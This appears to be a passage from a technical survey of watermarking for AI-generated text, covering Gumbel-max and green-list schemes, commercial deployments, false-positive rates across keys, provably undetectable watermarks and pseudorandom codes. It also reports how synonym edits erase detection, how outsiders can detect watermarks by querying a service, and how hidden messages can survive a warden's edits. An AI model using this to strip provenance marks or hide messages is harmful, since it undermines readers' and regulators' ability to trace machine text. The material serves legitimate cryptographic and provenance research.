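where D is relative entropy, here the average number of bits that the column reveals about the block. The key selects a column, and the program uses fresh randomness to draw a block from it, and then a token from that block according to the model's own probabilities. The detector looks up the table value that belongs to each token, converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and adds up −ln(1 − *r*), as in Aaronson's scheme.

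This variety makes the watermark harder to detect. With a 70% preference, two answers agree on a given choice 58% of the time, compared with 50% for an unmarked model and 100% for a fully keyed one. They agree on all of ten choices about once in 230 times, compared with once in 1,024 for the unmarked model. But a toy detector that knew which word the key preferred would need 100 such choices to reach four standard deviations, compared with 16 if the key determined every choice. Sander and colleagues prove more generally that no distribution-preserving scheme can gain more evidence from a token than the entropy it removes.

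textGrain loses additional signal because its table has a fixed number of columns. Under Aaronson's rule, a word with probability 0.001 can win only with a number extremely close to 1, so one rare word adds about 7.5 to the total on average. In textGrain, the best a rare word can do is to land on the highest of the *m* values in its row. With eight columns, its average score cannot exceed 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8, or about 2.7.

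Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, work out what this means for long texts in which the model was nearly always sure of the next word. Ignoring constants, textGrain is detectable in an unedited text of a million tokens only if the text contains the equivalent of more than about a thousand uncertain token choices, while Aaronson's scheme needs only a handful. They also construct a toy scheme that removes as much entropy as textGrain but is still detectable where textGrain is not, so the entropy budget itself is not the cause. More columns would help but would require more computation for every token.

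These limits apply to very long and very predictable texts, and on ordinary answers textGrain performs well. Sander and colleagues at Meta compared it with four other schemes on the open model Qwen3.5-9B, after adjusting each to give equally varied answers. TextSeal, Meta's earlier scheme, flips a coin for each token to decide which of two keys to use. Its detector has no access to the result, so it averages both scores, which halves the signal but reduces the noise only by a factor of √2. AutoMark and TextSeal2 instead blend each keyed number with fresh noise so that the result is still uniformly random and the race still gives every word its correct probability.

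| Scheme | 200-token answers detected | With speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| AutoMark | 91% | 60% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

All figures are for a false-positive rate of one in a thousand. The last column is for text generated with a common speedup, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all at once. When the large model rejects a draft, it draws a replacement from a corrected distribution. In this test, the baseline schemes drew the last token of each round with a separate key, which weakened the signal. TextSeal2 reuses what is left of the first race to run a second one with the same keys. OpenAI's own recipe for textGrain raises textGrain's figure from 67% to 84%, but the large model then accepts fewer drafts and produces about 5% fewer tokens per round.

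### The watermarks in use

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that machines can detect. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. This includes text that customers get from Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic warns that text from six older models may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes the temperature or the settings that discard unlikely tokens. Its detector is in private preview for regulators, journalists, researchers and similar organisations, and for some businesses that must check their own output.

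OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on October 5, 2026, calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company planned to mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks. Business customers anywhere can turn on the watermark in their own applications, where it is off by default. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector, which reports whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and nothing about the user.

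OpenAI also published detection rates for a detector designed to flag 1% of unmarked text. On passages about psychology, it detected the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and about 95% of 400-token passages. Rates were substantially lower for mathematics, as one would expect where there is less choice of words.

Editing reduces detection more than shortening does. For 400-token texts, 樊 reports a detection rate of 92% before editing, 66% after someone replaces 10% of the words with synonyms, and 17% after they replace 25%. Dao, Wu and colleagues report in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) that both SynthID-Text and textGrain compute their keyed numbers from the four preceding tokens. This window explains much of the drop, because changing a token spoils its own score and the next four. A token's score survives only if that token and the four before it are unchanged. If edits fall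 at random, the probability of this is 59% when 10% of the tokens change and 24% when 25% do. With a shorter window, more scores would survive editing, but the same window would also recur more often.

Even on unedited text, a 1% false-positive rate can be too high. Suppose someone checks 1,000 passages of 200 tokens, and 100 of them carry OpenAI's watermark. At the published rates, the detector flags 80 of those and 9 passages without it. If only 10 passages carry the watermark, the detector flags 8 of them and about 10 unmarked passages, so more than half of the flagged passages are false positives.

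Newer schemes aim for lower false-positive rates. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French AI company Mistral on December 2, 2026, describes a Gumbel-max watermark that uses several hidden keys to keep answers varied. Mistral reports that its detector finds 91 to 95% of marked texts at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

### Whether the stated error rates hold

The false-positive rates claimed for these detectors usually rest on a calculation like the one for Aaronson's scheme, in which unmarked text has an average score of 1 per token. That calculation treats the key as random, but a company draws one key and uses it for everything. If 90% of keys never flagged human writing and the other 10% flagged a tenth of it, the average rate would match a claimed rate of 1%, but a company that drew one of the bad keys would falsely flag 10% of human writing.

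Dao and colleagues tested how much the false-positive rate varies between keys. They took 12 collections of unmarked text, usually with 10,000 passages each, and ran every detector with 1,000 random keys and a target false-positive rate of 1%. They called a key bad if the detector using it flagged more than 1.5% of a collection. For green lists, Aaronson's scheme and TextSeal, the average rate stayed below the target, but around 10% of keys were bad on ordinary web pages and on Python code, and up to 15% were bad on the worst collection.

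This happens because different people use the same phrases. The tested versions of these three schemes use a window of one token, and many words follow "the". If a key happens to put common nouns on the green list after "the", it raises the score of almost every English text. With a window of four tokens, simplified versions of the green-list and Gumbel-max detectors had no bad keys on web pages, but a few remained on code, which often repeats long passages such as licence notices.

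textGrain, with its four-token window, did better. Its average rate was 1.00%, and at most 4.5% of keys were bad on any collection, though some flagged more than twice the advertised share.

SynthID-Text's more powerful detector uses a learned score. No formula predicts how that score behaves on unmarked text, so the operator must set the threshold from a sample. Dao and colleagues set it for each key on 10,000 web pages. On other pages from the same collection, the false-positive rate stayed close to the 1% target. On unmarked Python code, every key was bad, and the average key flagged more than a third of the passages. The false-positive rate also drifted when they set the threshold on pages from one year and tested it on pages from later years. SynthID-Text's simpler detector, which averages the marks and has an approximate formula, had an average false-positive rate below 1%, and at most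 5.1% of its keys were bad.

It is unclear how far this applies to Gemini and Claude, because Google and Anthropic haven't published the details of their detectors. Dao and colleagues only suspect that the learned score is the version in use, and they also had to rebuild textGrain's detector from OpenAI's report. But Google and Anthropic could easily check the result with their own keys, and Anthropic has good reason to because Claude writes so much code.

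A stricter threshold solves the problem for detectors with a formula. If the false-positive rate, averaged over keys, is at most 0.0025%, then no more than 0.5% of keys can have a rate above 0.5%, because otherwise those keys alone would raise the average above 0.0025%. The chance of either drawing a bad key or getting a false alarm from a good one is then at most 1%. With this threshold, Dao and colleagues found no bad keys for any scheme that has a formula. On texts of 1,000 tokens, detection fell from 98.6% to 95.3% for Aaronson's scheme and stayed at 99.9% for textGrain, but it fell more on short passages. The argument does not apply to a detector whose threshold comes from a sample, since new kinds of text can push its average rate above the limit too.

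The same reasoning shows why cryptographers, who require negligible error rates, can state soundness over a random key with little worry. If the error rate averages 2<sup>−64</sup> over keys, at most one key in 2<sup>32</sup> flags more than one innocent passage in 2<sup>32</sup>. With Aaronson's score, a threshold that strict requires about 440 fair choices between two words, instead of 64.

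## Undetectable watermarks: the definition, the construction and the entropy they need

The watermarks that companies use today preserve the distribution of a single answer at best, so repeated prompts can reveal them. In 2023, Christ and colleagues published a scheme and proved that no efficient observer without the key can tell its output from unwatermarked text, whatever prompts they choose. The tradeoff is that the proof guarantees detection only in texts far longer than a chatbot normally writes.

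### The observer's game

In the game that defines undetectability, the observer has a copy of the unmarked model and can compute its next-token distribution for any prompt. They can also send prompts to a service that runs either the unmarked model or the marked one with a randomly drawn key. The observer chooses each prompt after reading the earlier answers, and finally guesses whether the service is marked. The scheme is undetectable if every efficient observer is almost equally likely to guess "marked" in both cases. The observer may know everything about how the watermark works except the key.

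"Efficient" and "almost" mean the same as in computational indistinguishability. Both depend on the key's length in bits, which Christ and colleagues call the security parameter λ.

*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) describes distribution preservation as an easier version of this game, in which the observer sees only one text from the service. In the harder version, the observer can first use the marked model as much as they like. A scheme that passes the harder version also passes the easier one, but a scheme that passes the easier one may fail the harder one. Wang and Shang conclude that green lists, Aaronson's scheme and a scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues, which reads its random numbers from a fixed list, are all detectable.

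Besides soundness, Christ and colleagues require completeness, which means that the detector almost never misses an answer whose surprisal is high enough for its length. A stronger version applies the same rule to every unbroken excerpt of the answer.

An undetectable watermark needs a secret key, because anyone who could run the detector could tell watermarked text from the model's ordinary output. An operator could still publish the key to let everyone check texts. The watermark would then be detectable, but it would not lower the quality of the text for any purpose unrelated to the key.

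### Discarding whole answers

Christ and colleagues begin with a simple scheme that resembles Hopper and colleagues' rejection sampling. The program writes a complete answer and applies a keyed function that returns *b* bits. If all the bits are 0, it sends the answer. Otherwise it discards the answer and writes another. The detector applies the same function to a text and checks for *b* zeros, so it flags an unrelated text with probability 2<sup>−*b*</sup>.

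If a predictable answer failed the check, this program would keep looping, because each new draft would be the same text and fail again. The program therefore sends an answer unmarked if its surprisal is at most 6λ bits. Above that limit, there are so many possible answers that the program practically never tests the same one twice. Each test then works like fresh coin flips, independent of the answer's content, so discarding the failures leaves the distribution of answers unchanged.

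The scheme is too slow to use. With *b* = 20, the false-positive rate is about one in a million, but the program has to write about a million drafts for every answer it marks. The mark is also fragile, since changing one word gives the function a new input.

### Marking one bit at a time

The main construction embeds the watermark as the program generates text, so it never discards a draft. It treats the text as a string of bits. GPT-4's vocabulary has 100,277 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to give each token its own binary code, and the program selects a token by picking the bits of its code in order.

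Suppose the codes in the weather example are 00 for "grey", 01 for "overcast", 10 for "gloomy" and 11 for "cloudy". The first bit is 1 with probability 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. If it is 0, only "grey" and "overcast" remain, and the second bit is 1 with probability 0.30/0.80 = 0.375. "Overcast" therefore appears with probability 0.80 × 0.375 = 0.30, as it should. The surprisals of the bits add up to the surprisal of the token.

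To pick a bit, the program takes a number *u* between 0 and 1 and writes 1 if *u* is at most *p*, the probability of a 1. If *u* is uniformly random, the bit is 1 with probability exactly *p*. The watermark instead computes *u* with a pseudorandom function, so the scheme must specify what input to give the function.

If the numbers depended only on the position in the text, every answer would use the same ones, and two answers to the same prompt would be identical. Numbering the answers would solve this, but the operator would have to keep a count across all its machines, and the detector would have to try every answer number used so far. A random label for each answer would need no count, but the detector would need the label, and the program cannot write it into the text without changing the text.

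Christ and colleagues solve this by starting the watermark late and using the answer's unmarked opening as its label. When the surprisals of the opening add up to λ bits, the program takes the text so far as the seed *r*. It then computes the number *u* for each later bit *i* from the key, *r* and the position *i*.

A second version can detect the watermark in an excerpt that lacks the beginning of the answer. It divides the text into blocks and uses each block as the seed for the next. A block of ℓ bits ends when its surprisal reaches (2/ln 2)·λ·√ℓ. Every seed after the first block is marked text, which is safe because marked text looks as random as unmarked text to anyone without the key. The excerpt must contain two complete blocks in a row.

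### Trying every seed

The detector cannot calculate where a seed ends, because that depends on the surprisals and therefore on the prompt. It tries every possibility instead. For each candidate seed, it recomputes *u* for the bits that follow and gives each bit a score:

- ln(1/*u*) if the bit is 1
- ln(1/(1 − *u*)) if the bit is 0

The detector flags the text if the total score for *n* bits is more than *n* + λ√*n* for any candidate seed. As in Aaronson's scheme, each bit's score has an average and a standard deviation of 1 if the text is unmarked or the seed is wrong, so the threshold is λ standard deviations above the average total.

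With the right seed, a 1 appears only when *u* is at most *p*, so its score is at least ln(1/*p*). The same reasoning applies to a 0. The total for a marked stretch is therefore the total for unmarked text plus ln 2 (about 0.69) times the stretch's surprisal.

A fair bit has an average score of 1.69, which is higher than the 1.5 that Aaronson's scheme gets from a fair choice between two words. But the binary code uses 17 bits for a fair choice between two tokens, and the model's probabilities completely determine 16 of them, so those 16 add noise and no signal. Reaching four standard deviations would take about 570 such tokens, compared with 64 under Aaronson's scheme. Christ and colleagues suggest a Huffman code, which would reduce this noise by giving common tokens shorter codes.

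Trying all the seeds is also slow. For a text of *L* bits, the detector for complete answers computes about *L*<sup>2</sup>/2 pseudorandom numbers. The detector for excerpts has to try every beginning and end of a seed block, so it computes about *L*<sup>3</sup>/6. A text of 1,000 tokens has 17,000 bits, so the two detectors would compute about 145 million and 800 billion numbers, respectively. Each additional seed gives an unwatermarked text another chance to cross the threshold. The soundness proof allows for this by multiplying the false-alarm probability for a single attempt by the number of attempts.

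### Why more answers do not help the observer

The proof of undetectability first replaces the pseudorandom function with a truly random one, a change that no efficient observer can notice. This allows an exact comparison of the marked and unmarked models.

Both models write the seed in the same way, with true randomness. If the seed is new, the random function returns numbers that nobody has seen, so the rest of the answer also follows the model's own distribution. Only a repeated seed can reveal the watermark.

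An observer might try to cause a repeat by pasting the opening of an earlier answer into a prompt and asking the model to copy it. Each copied word then has probability close to 1, so the total surprisal is too small for the opening to become a seed. Under any prompt, an old seed can serve as a seed again only if its surprisal is at least λ, in which case the model writes it with probability at most 2<sup>−λ</sup>. After *t* − 1 answers, the chance that the next one repeats a seed is therefore at most (*t* − 1)·2<sup>−λ</sup>. With λ = 128, the chance of even one repeat among a billion answers is below 10<sup>−20</sup>.

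The argument puts no condition on the prompts or on the model's entropy, because the program leaves predictable answers unmarked.

An observer with unlimited time could still detect the watermark by trying every key. According to a lemma by Christ and colleagues, if every answer carries the mark, about ten answers per bit of the key are enough, or about 1,280 for a 128-bit key.

The completeness guarantee covers one answer to one prompt, but people usually refine their prompts and combine parts of several answers. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* proves that the detector also works then, if the final text contains an unchanged stretch of one of the answers and that stretch has enough surprisal.

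### How much text the guarantee needs

For the version that works with excerpts, Christ and colleagues prove that the detector almost always finds the mark in a stretch of *L* bits if the surprisal of that stretch is at least

(8/ln 2)·λ·√*L*

The square root appears because the noise in the score grows with √*L*. The factor 8/ln 2 is about 11.54, so with λ = 10 the stretch needs a surprisal of at least 115.4·√*L*. In the best case, every bit of the text was a fair coin flip and the surprisal is *L*. The condition then becomes √*L* ≥ 115.4, so *L* must be at least about 13,300.

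Text from a language model is much more predictable than coin flips. If every token has a surprisal of 1 bit and is encoded in 17 bits, the condition requires about 226,000 tokens, the length of a long novel.

Setting λ = 10 also provides no security, because a 10-bit key has only 1,024 possible values and an observer could quickly try them all. Nor would the detector be sound. In a text of 13,300 bits it would try about 88 million seed blocks, and the single bit after a seed crosses the threshold of 11 with probability e<sup>−11</sup>, or about one in 60,000, so one innocent text would produce around 1,500 false alarms. With λ = 128, a common key length, the condition requires about 2.2 million fair coin flips, or 37 million tokens at 1 bit each.

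Under the theorem, as λ grows, the error probabilities become negligible and the surprisal needed grows only in proportion to λ√*L*. As often with asymptotic guarantees, this does not imply that the scheme works on a two-page essay with a 128-bit key.

The scheme may still work on such an essay, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the detector has the right seed and λ is 10, the average score of a fully random marked block crosses the threshold after about 208 bits. The proof requires eight times as much surprisal relative to √*L*, which makes the text 64 times as long. Two of the eight parts cover an incomplete block at the start of the excerpt, two cover the seed block, and two cover the marked block, including one in case its score is low by chance. The remaining two cover blocks that overshoot their target.

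An engineer could also choose the key length, seed length and detection threshold separately instead of using one λ for all three. The scheme might then work on much shorter texts, but the engineer would have to calculate the error rates because the theorem would no longer give them.

### Forced answers cannot carry the mark

No undetectable watermark can mark an answer when the prompt allows only one. The marked model must give that answer, because an observer with a copy of the unmarked model would notice any other. The text is also fixed before anyone draws a key, so soundness requires that the detector almost never flag it, even when the marked model produced it.

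A prompt with only a few possible answers is almost as hard to watermark as a prompt with one. Suppose that a prompt has 1,000 equally likely answers (a surprisal of about 10 bits) and that the detector's false-positive rate is one in a million. The chance that a random key flags at least one of the answers is then at most 0.1%. The marked model has to give one of the same answers, so the detector can find its mark at most 0.1% of the time. More generally, Christ and colleagues prove that if a scheme marks a noticeable share of the answers with surprisal up to *t*, an observer can detect it with a number of prompts that grows exponentially in *t*.

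If a model gives a fixed refusal half of the time, the detector can find the mark in at most about half of its answers, even if the others are varied enough to make the average entropy high.

The simplest case is a factual question, such as which element has atomic number 79. If the user wants a one-word answer, "gold" cannot carry an undetectable mark. A longer answer can carry one in the wording around the fact, but the mark is lost if a student copies only the word "gold" into a quiz.

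Light proofreading is similar. If a user pastes in a 400-word letter and asks for spelling corrections only, the model copies almost every word with near certainty. If four places each have two equally good corrections, the model has 16 possible outputs, and a detector with a false-positive rate of one in a million can flag the corrected letter with a probability of at most 16 in a million. This seems right, since the user wrote the letter.

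The grammar of the programming language, the names already in use and the task determine much of the code a model writes. Some choice remains in new names, comments and the order of steps, so a long program may have enough surprisal for an undetectable watermark. But a short function often has very little, even if the model wrote all of it, so an undetectable watermark won't help an employer or teacher find out where it came from. A green list with a strong enough preference can mark such code by replacing tokens that the model would almost certainly have chosen.

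### Long texts made of predictable words

A text can have little surprisal per word and still have a lot in total. A thousand words with 1 bit each add up to 1,000 bits, so the impossibility proof does not apply. Christ and colleagues' scheme can mark such a text if it is long enough, but the mark does not survive scattered edits, because changing one bit of a seed gives the detector the wrong numbers for the whole next block.

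Later undetectable schemes tolerate scattered edits by using pseudorandom codes, which are error-correcting codes whose codewords look random without the key. But their proofs require a surprisal per token that grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size or of λ. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) removed this requirement in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*. Their scheme only needs a fixed share of the tokens in a sufficiently long stretch to have at least 1 bit of surprisal each, however large the vocabulary is.

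The program assigns a random bit, 0 or 1, to every token in the vocabulary. It also generates a fresh codeword for each block of text, with one bit for each token in the block. At each step, it draws two candidate tokens from the model. If their assigned bits differ, it writes the candidate whose bit matches the codeword's next bit. If the bits are the same, it writes one of the two at random. The codeword looks like a series of fair coin flips, so each token keeps its usual probability. The detector reads the assigned bits of the tokens in a text and checks whether they resemble a codeword.

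The text matches the codeword only weakly. A token with a surprisal of 1 bit has probability one half, so the two candidates are the same token up to half of the time. When they differ, they still have the same assigned bit half of the time. The program can therefore choose the right bit in at least a quarter of such cases and is right half of the time in the others, which gives at least 5/8 overall. If one token in five has 1 bit of surprisal and the rest are certain, the text may agree with the codeword in only 52.5% of places. Even a detector that knew the codeword would need about 6,400 tokens for the surplus over chance to reach four standard deviations. Mazor and colleagues prove that detection works for long enough texts, which again leaves open whether it works for texts of ordinary length.

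Their main theorem guarantees that the mark survives when an adversary replaces almost half of the tokens, provided that the adversary decides in advance how to replace each token in the vocabulary, for example with a random choice from a list of synonyms. Chance must then determine which places in the text change. This covers a program that swaps words using a thesaurus or blacks out words at random, but not a person who reads the text and decides sentence by sentence what to rewrite. The theorem also assumes that learning parity with noise, a standard problem in cryptography, is very hard.

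Deletions are harder to handle, because removing a token shifts the rest of the text out of alignment with the codeword. Mazor and colleagues can handle random deletions, but only by using a code that nobody has yet constructed or by assuming that the prompt leads to mismatches between text and codeword that occur independently and at the same rate everywhere. They admit that this assumption is rather unrealistic for natural language, where a few uncertain words appear among many predictable ones.

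The proven result for an adversary who may choose every edit is much weaker, and it also depends on a less established conjecture about codes. The mark survives if the adversary changes a small enough share of the text. This share is roughly proportional to the fourth power of the share of tokens that have 1 bit of surprisal, so a text with half as many uncertain tokens tolerates only about a sixteenth as many edits.

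No scheme can do very well against such an adversary when entropy is low. Mazor and colleagues consider a model that writes a long series of the words "Zero" and "One", each with probability one half. By changing at most half of the words, an adversary can turn the series into any of about half of all possible series. If none of these changes removes the watermark, the detector must flag about half of all random series, which makes it unsound.

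### Testing a service from outside

According to the proofs, an outsider who sends enough prompts can detect a watermark that is only distribution-preserving. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues developed statistical tests that do this in practice in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024). Their tests assume a weaker observer than the formal game does, one who can send prompts and read the replies but cannot see probabilities or change the temperature.

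One test for green lists prompts the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought" followed by a repeated digit, using a random word from a list of four fruits. The repeated digit fills the window that determines the green list. If the model picks a certain fruit often after one digit and rarely after another, whichever verb comes before the digits, the preference probably comes from a key. The test shuffles the results many times to estimate how often chance would produce a pattern this strong.

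Another test is for schemes like that of Kuditipudi and colleagues, which preserve the distribution of a single answer. The key is a long list of random numbers, and each answer starts at a random place in the list and reads on from there. The same prompt and the same starting place always give the same answer, so a list of *k* entries allows at most *k* different answers to a prompt. The expected number of different answers in *n* requests is

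*k*·(1 − (1 − 1/*k*)<sup>*n*</sup>)

With 256 entries, 1,000 requests for a story would produce about 251 different stories, while an unmarked model would be expected to write 1,000. After only 20 requests, the chance that two stories are identical is about one half.

Other distribution-preserving schemes record the windows they have used and turn the watermark off when one recurs. This prevents some of the repetition, but it also lets an outsider see the model's output with and without the watermark. The outsider can test for a watermark by repeatedly asking the model to choose between two fruits, then comparing how often it picks each one when the record probably contains the relevant window and when it does not. If the frequencies differ, the model is probably watermarked.

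Gloaguen and colleagues ran the tests on seven variants of these schemes and five open models, and found both the distribution-preserving and the distribution-changing schemes easy to detect. They also showed, using GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, that the tests can be run on commercial services at very little cost. The results are consistent with the proofs, since the guarantees for these schemes cover a single answer, but they contradict the designers of some of the schemes, who had suggested that preserving the distribution would hide the watermark from users. Each test checks for one known weakness, so a service that passes all of them could still have another kind of watermark.

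A scheme can also defeat a particular test without becoming undetectable. Wang and Shang modified the fixed list so that after each token the program moves at random to one of the next *d* entries. With *d* = 2, the number of possible paths doubles with every token. A 50-token answer with a 256-entry list has about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> paths, so a test that looks for identical answers is impractical. Their detector is also much faster, taking about 8 seconds for a 256-token text, compared with 34 minutes for their own optimised version of the original scheme's detector.

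The first token of every answer still depends on one of only 256 fixed entries. If someone asks for a random digit and the unmarked model gives each digit a probability of 10%, the marked model's frequencies will typically differ from that by about two percentage points, which would be detectable after a few thousand requests. Wang and Shang do prove undetectability, but for a separate theoretical construction that relies on a variant of the learning-parity-with-noise problem.

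## Pseudorandom codes: watermarks that survive edits

Ordinary editing destroys the undetectable watermark that Christ, Gunn and Zamir published in 2023, because its detector uses a stretch of the text as its seed, and that stretch must be unchanged. With a 128-bit key and 1 bit of surprisal per token, the seed is at least 128 tokens long. If an editor replaces one token in twenty at random, a 128-token seed survives intact with probability 0.95<sup>128</sup>, or about one in 700.

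A shorter seed would be more likely to survive edits, but it would also recur more often. Christ and Gunn (2024) quantify this trade-off in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* for schemes in which the preceding ℓ bits determine the next random number. Such a scheme tolerates only error rates well below 1/ℓ, and its inputs begin to repeat after about 2<sup>ℓ/2</sup> texts. Surviving a fixed error rate such as 5% therefore requires a small ℓ, which lets an observer notice the repetition after only a few texts.

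Christ and Gunn use random-looking numbers that contain a hidden pattern of their own. For every answer, the program generates a new codeword of a secret error-correcting code, and the bits of this codeword influence the choice of words. The finished text resembles the codeword closely enough for the detector to read off a copy with errors. No stretch of the text has to survive exactly, because the code tolerates errors anywhere. (The same method works for pictures, where the codeword goes into the random numbers from which the image model starts.)

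### Looking random while carrying redundancy

A pseudorandom code consists of three algorithms, which Mazor and colleagues call Gen, Encode and Decode. Gen draws a secret key. Encode uses the key and fresh randomness to turn a message into a codeword, so the same message gives a different codeword at every call. Decode takes the key and a string and returns either the message or a symbol meaning that the string contains no message. A simple watermark needs only one message, "marked".

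An efficient observer without the key must be unable to distinguish codewords from random bits, however many codewords they request. Decode must still recover the message after a stated kind and amount of error. It must also reject any string fixed before the key was drawn, which ensures the watermark's soundness.

The two demands conflict because error correction needs redundancy, and redundancy is usually visible. The simplest error-correcting code repeats every bit three times, so 010 becomes 000111000. The receiver can repair one error in each group by majority vote, but only one in 64 random strings of nine bits has this form. Encryption can make a message look random, but the usual methods tolerate hardly any errors. If the sender adds redundancy after encrypting, the codeword has visible structure again.

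*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth et al., 2024) points out that any undetectable watermark that survives errors must contain a pseudorandom code. Suppose someone asks the watermarked model for a random sequence of the words "apple" and "orange". Each answer must look like fresh coin flips, or the watermark would be detectable. The detector must flag the answer even after some words have changed, but must not flag unrelated sequences. The model with this prompt is therefore the code's encoder, and the watermark detector is its decoder.

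### Secret parity checks

Christ and Gunn build their code from parity checks. A parity check is a small set of positions, such as 3, 8 and 11, at which every codeword must have an even number of 1s. The secret key is a long list of such sets, chosen at random. A random string passes each check with probability one half, so it passes about half of the checks on the list.

Along with the list, Gen computes a table of bit strings that satisfy every check. To make a codeword, Encode picks some of these strings at random and adds them position by position, writing 1 where an odd number of them have a 1. The sum also satisfies every check. Encode then flips each bit with a small probability.

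Encode adds these random errors to hide linear relations among the codewords. If the table has 200 strings, any 201 error-free codewords satisfy such a relation, which an observer could find by solving linear equations.

The detector counts how many checks a string passes. If each bit is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, a check on *t* positions still comes out even with probability

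1/2 + (1 − 2η)<sup>*t*</sup>/2

The last column of the table below estimates how many checks it takes for the count to exceed the average for unrelated text by four standard deviations, if the checks are independent.

| Positions per check | Bits in error | Checks passed | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 75.6% | 61 |
| 3 | 25% | 56.3% | 1,024 |
| 10 | 10% | 55.4% | about 1,400 |
| 10 | 25% | 50.05% | about 17 million |

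Small checks are much easier for the detector to use, but also easier for an outsider to find. A codeword of 16,384 bits has about 7 × 10<sup>11</sup> possible sets of three positions, and an outsider with many codewords could test each set to see whether its bits add up to an even number too often. Christ and Gunn therefore let the size of the checks grow with the logarithm of the codeword's length. If the checks grew any faster, the detector could no longer handle a constant error rate.

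The string of all zeros would pass every check under any key, so Encode adds a fixed random mask to each codeword, and Decode removes it before counting. When a long answer contains several codewords, the watermark also needs a fresh mask for each one. The model's later words depend partly on earlier ones, so without these masks the errors in one codeword could depend on the secret structure of the codewords before it. Christ and Gunn missed this in the first version of their paper, so their proofs of detection and robustness were incorrect. They added the masks in a revision.

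### The assumptions behind the code

The pseudorandomness of these codes relies on the assumption that learning parity with noise is hard. In this problem, someone picks a secret string of bits and reveals whether each of many random selections of those bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. A fixed share of the answers are wrong. The problem is hard if nobody can efficiently tell the answers from coin flips.

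A codeword is a list of answers of exactly this kind, except that Gen's table is not completely random, because it has to satisfy the secret checks. Christ and Gunn deal with this in two ways. If the table is narrow enough, they can prove that it is statistically close to random. But the secret string is then short, so they have to assume that the problem is hard even for attackers whose running time is exponential in the square root of the codeword's length. With a wider table, they need the problem to be hard only for polynomial-time attackers, but they also have to assume that nobody can efficiently detect a hidden parity check in an otherwise random table. This second assumption, called "planted XOR", is less well established. A reviewer pointed out that it was false for the original paper's parameters, and Christ and Gunn changed them without giving up any result.

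Under either set of assumptions, the table can be public. Anyone could then write codewords, but only the holder of the list of checks could recognise them. *New constructions of pseudorandom codes* (Ghentiyala and Guruswami, 2024) later gave constructions based on other assumptions, including an assumption about a well-known pseudorandom generator whose output bits each depend on only a few input bits.

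### Writing a codeword into a text

To use the code, the program treats the text as a string of bits, as in the 2023 scheme. Suppose that the model gives the next bit a probability *p* of being 1, and that the next bit of the codeword is *c*. The program follows this rule:

- If *p* is at most 1/2, it writes 1 with probability 2*p* when *c* is 1, and always writes 0 when *c* is 0.
- If *p* is above 1/2, it always writes 1 when *c* is 1, and writes 1 with probability 2*p* − 1 when *c* is 0.

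To anyone without the key, *c* looks like a fair coin flip. In the first case, the text bit is 1 with probability ½ × 2*p* = *p*. In the second case, it is 1 with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × (2*p* − 1), which is also *p*. The watermark therefore changes the model's distribution only in ways that no efficient observer can notice.

The text bit doesn't always match the codeword. If *p* is at most 1/2, they agree with probability 2*p* when *c* is 1 and with certainty when *c* is 0, an average of 1/2 + *p*. By the same calculation, the average is 1/2 + (1 − *p*) if *p* is above 1/2. In both cases the text bit agrees with the codeword with probability

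1/2 + min(*p*, 1 − *p*)

| Probability of a 1 | Agreement with the codeword | Three-position checks passed | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 16 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 50.4% | 250,000 |
| 0.01 | 51% | 50.0004% | 250 billion |

The last two columns exclude the errors that Encode adds. In the binary version of the weather example, the first bit is 1 with probability 0.20, so it matches the codeword 70% of the time. If the first bit is 0, the second bit is 1 with probability 0.375 and matches 87.5% of the time.

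Low entropy therefore acts like transmission noise, because a predictable bit conveys little about the codeword even before anyone edits the text. This noise also requires longer codewords, since a check works only if the errors at all its positions cancel out. For choices between words with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, three-position checks need codewords about a thousand times as long as the text that Aaronson's scheme needs, and checks that small are not secure.

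Editing adds errors to this noise. The quantity 1 − 2η is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an unrelated string, and when independent errors follow one another, their values of 1 − 2η multiply. If the text matches the codeword in 60% of places, the quantity is 0.2, and an editor who flips 10% of the bits at random reduces it to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The product is zero only if one of the sources of error is completely random, so Christ and Gunn can prove that the detector finds the mark in any sufficiently long text with enough entropy, for any random error rate below one half. To allow for cropping, the program writes many short codewords in a row, and the detector needs only one of them.

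*Concrete Cryptanalysis of the Permuted Reed–Solomon Pseudorandom Code for LLM Watermarking* (Liu and Sakzad, 2026) reports measurements of the embedding noise in ordinary English text. On average, a bit fails to match the codeword with probability 0.392 for GPT-2 and 0.445 for Llama-2-7B. About two thirds of Llama's bits were so predictable that they matched little more often than chance. By the formula above, even three-position checks would need about 10,000 tokens of GPT-2's text or 600,000 tokens of Llama's at these average noise rates.

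The code also works for hidden messages. If Alice uses the bits of a codeword in place of her encrypted bits in Hopper and colleagues' rejection sampling, Bob can decode her message even after the warden has changed some of the letters. Alice and Bob don't need to keep a synchronised counter, as they did in the active-warden system of 2002. Christ and Gunn can also encode long messages efficiently. They encode a short random seed in a robust but inefficient codeword, stretch the seed into a long random-looking mask, and use the mask to hide an ordinary error-correcting encoding of the message.

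### When words go missing

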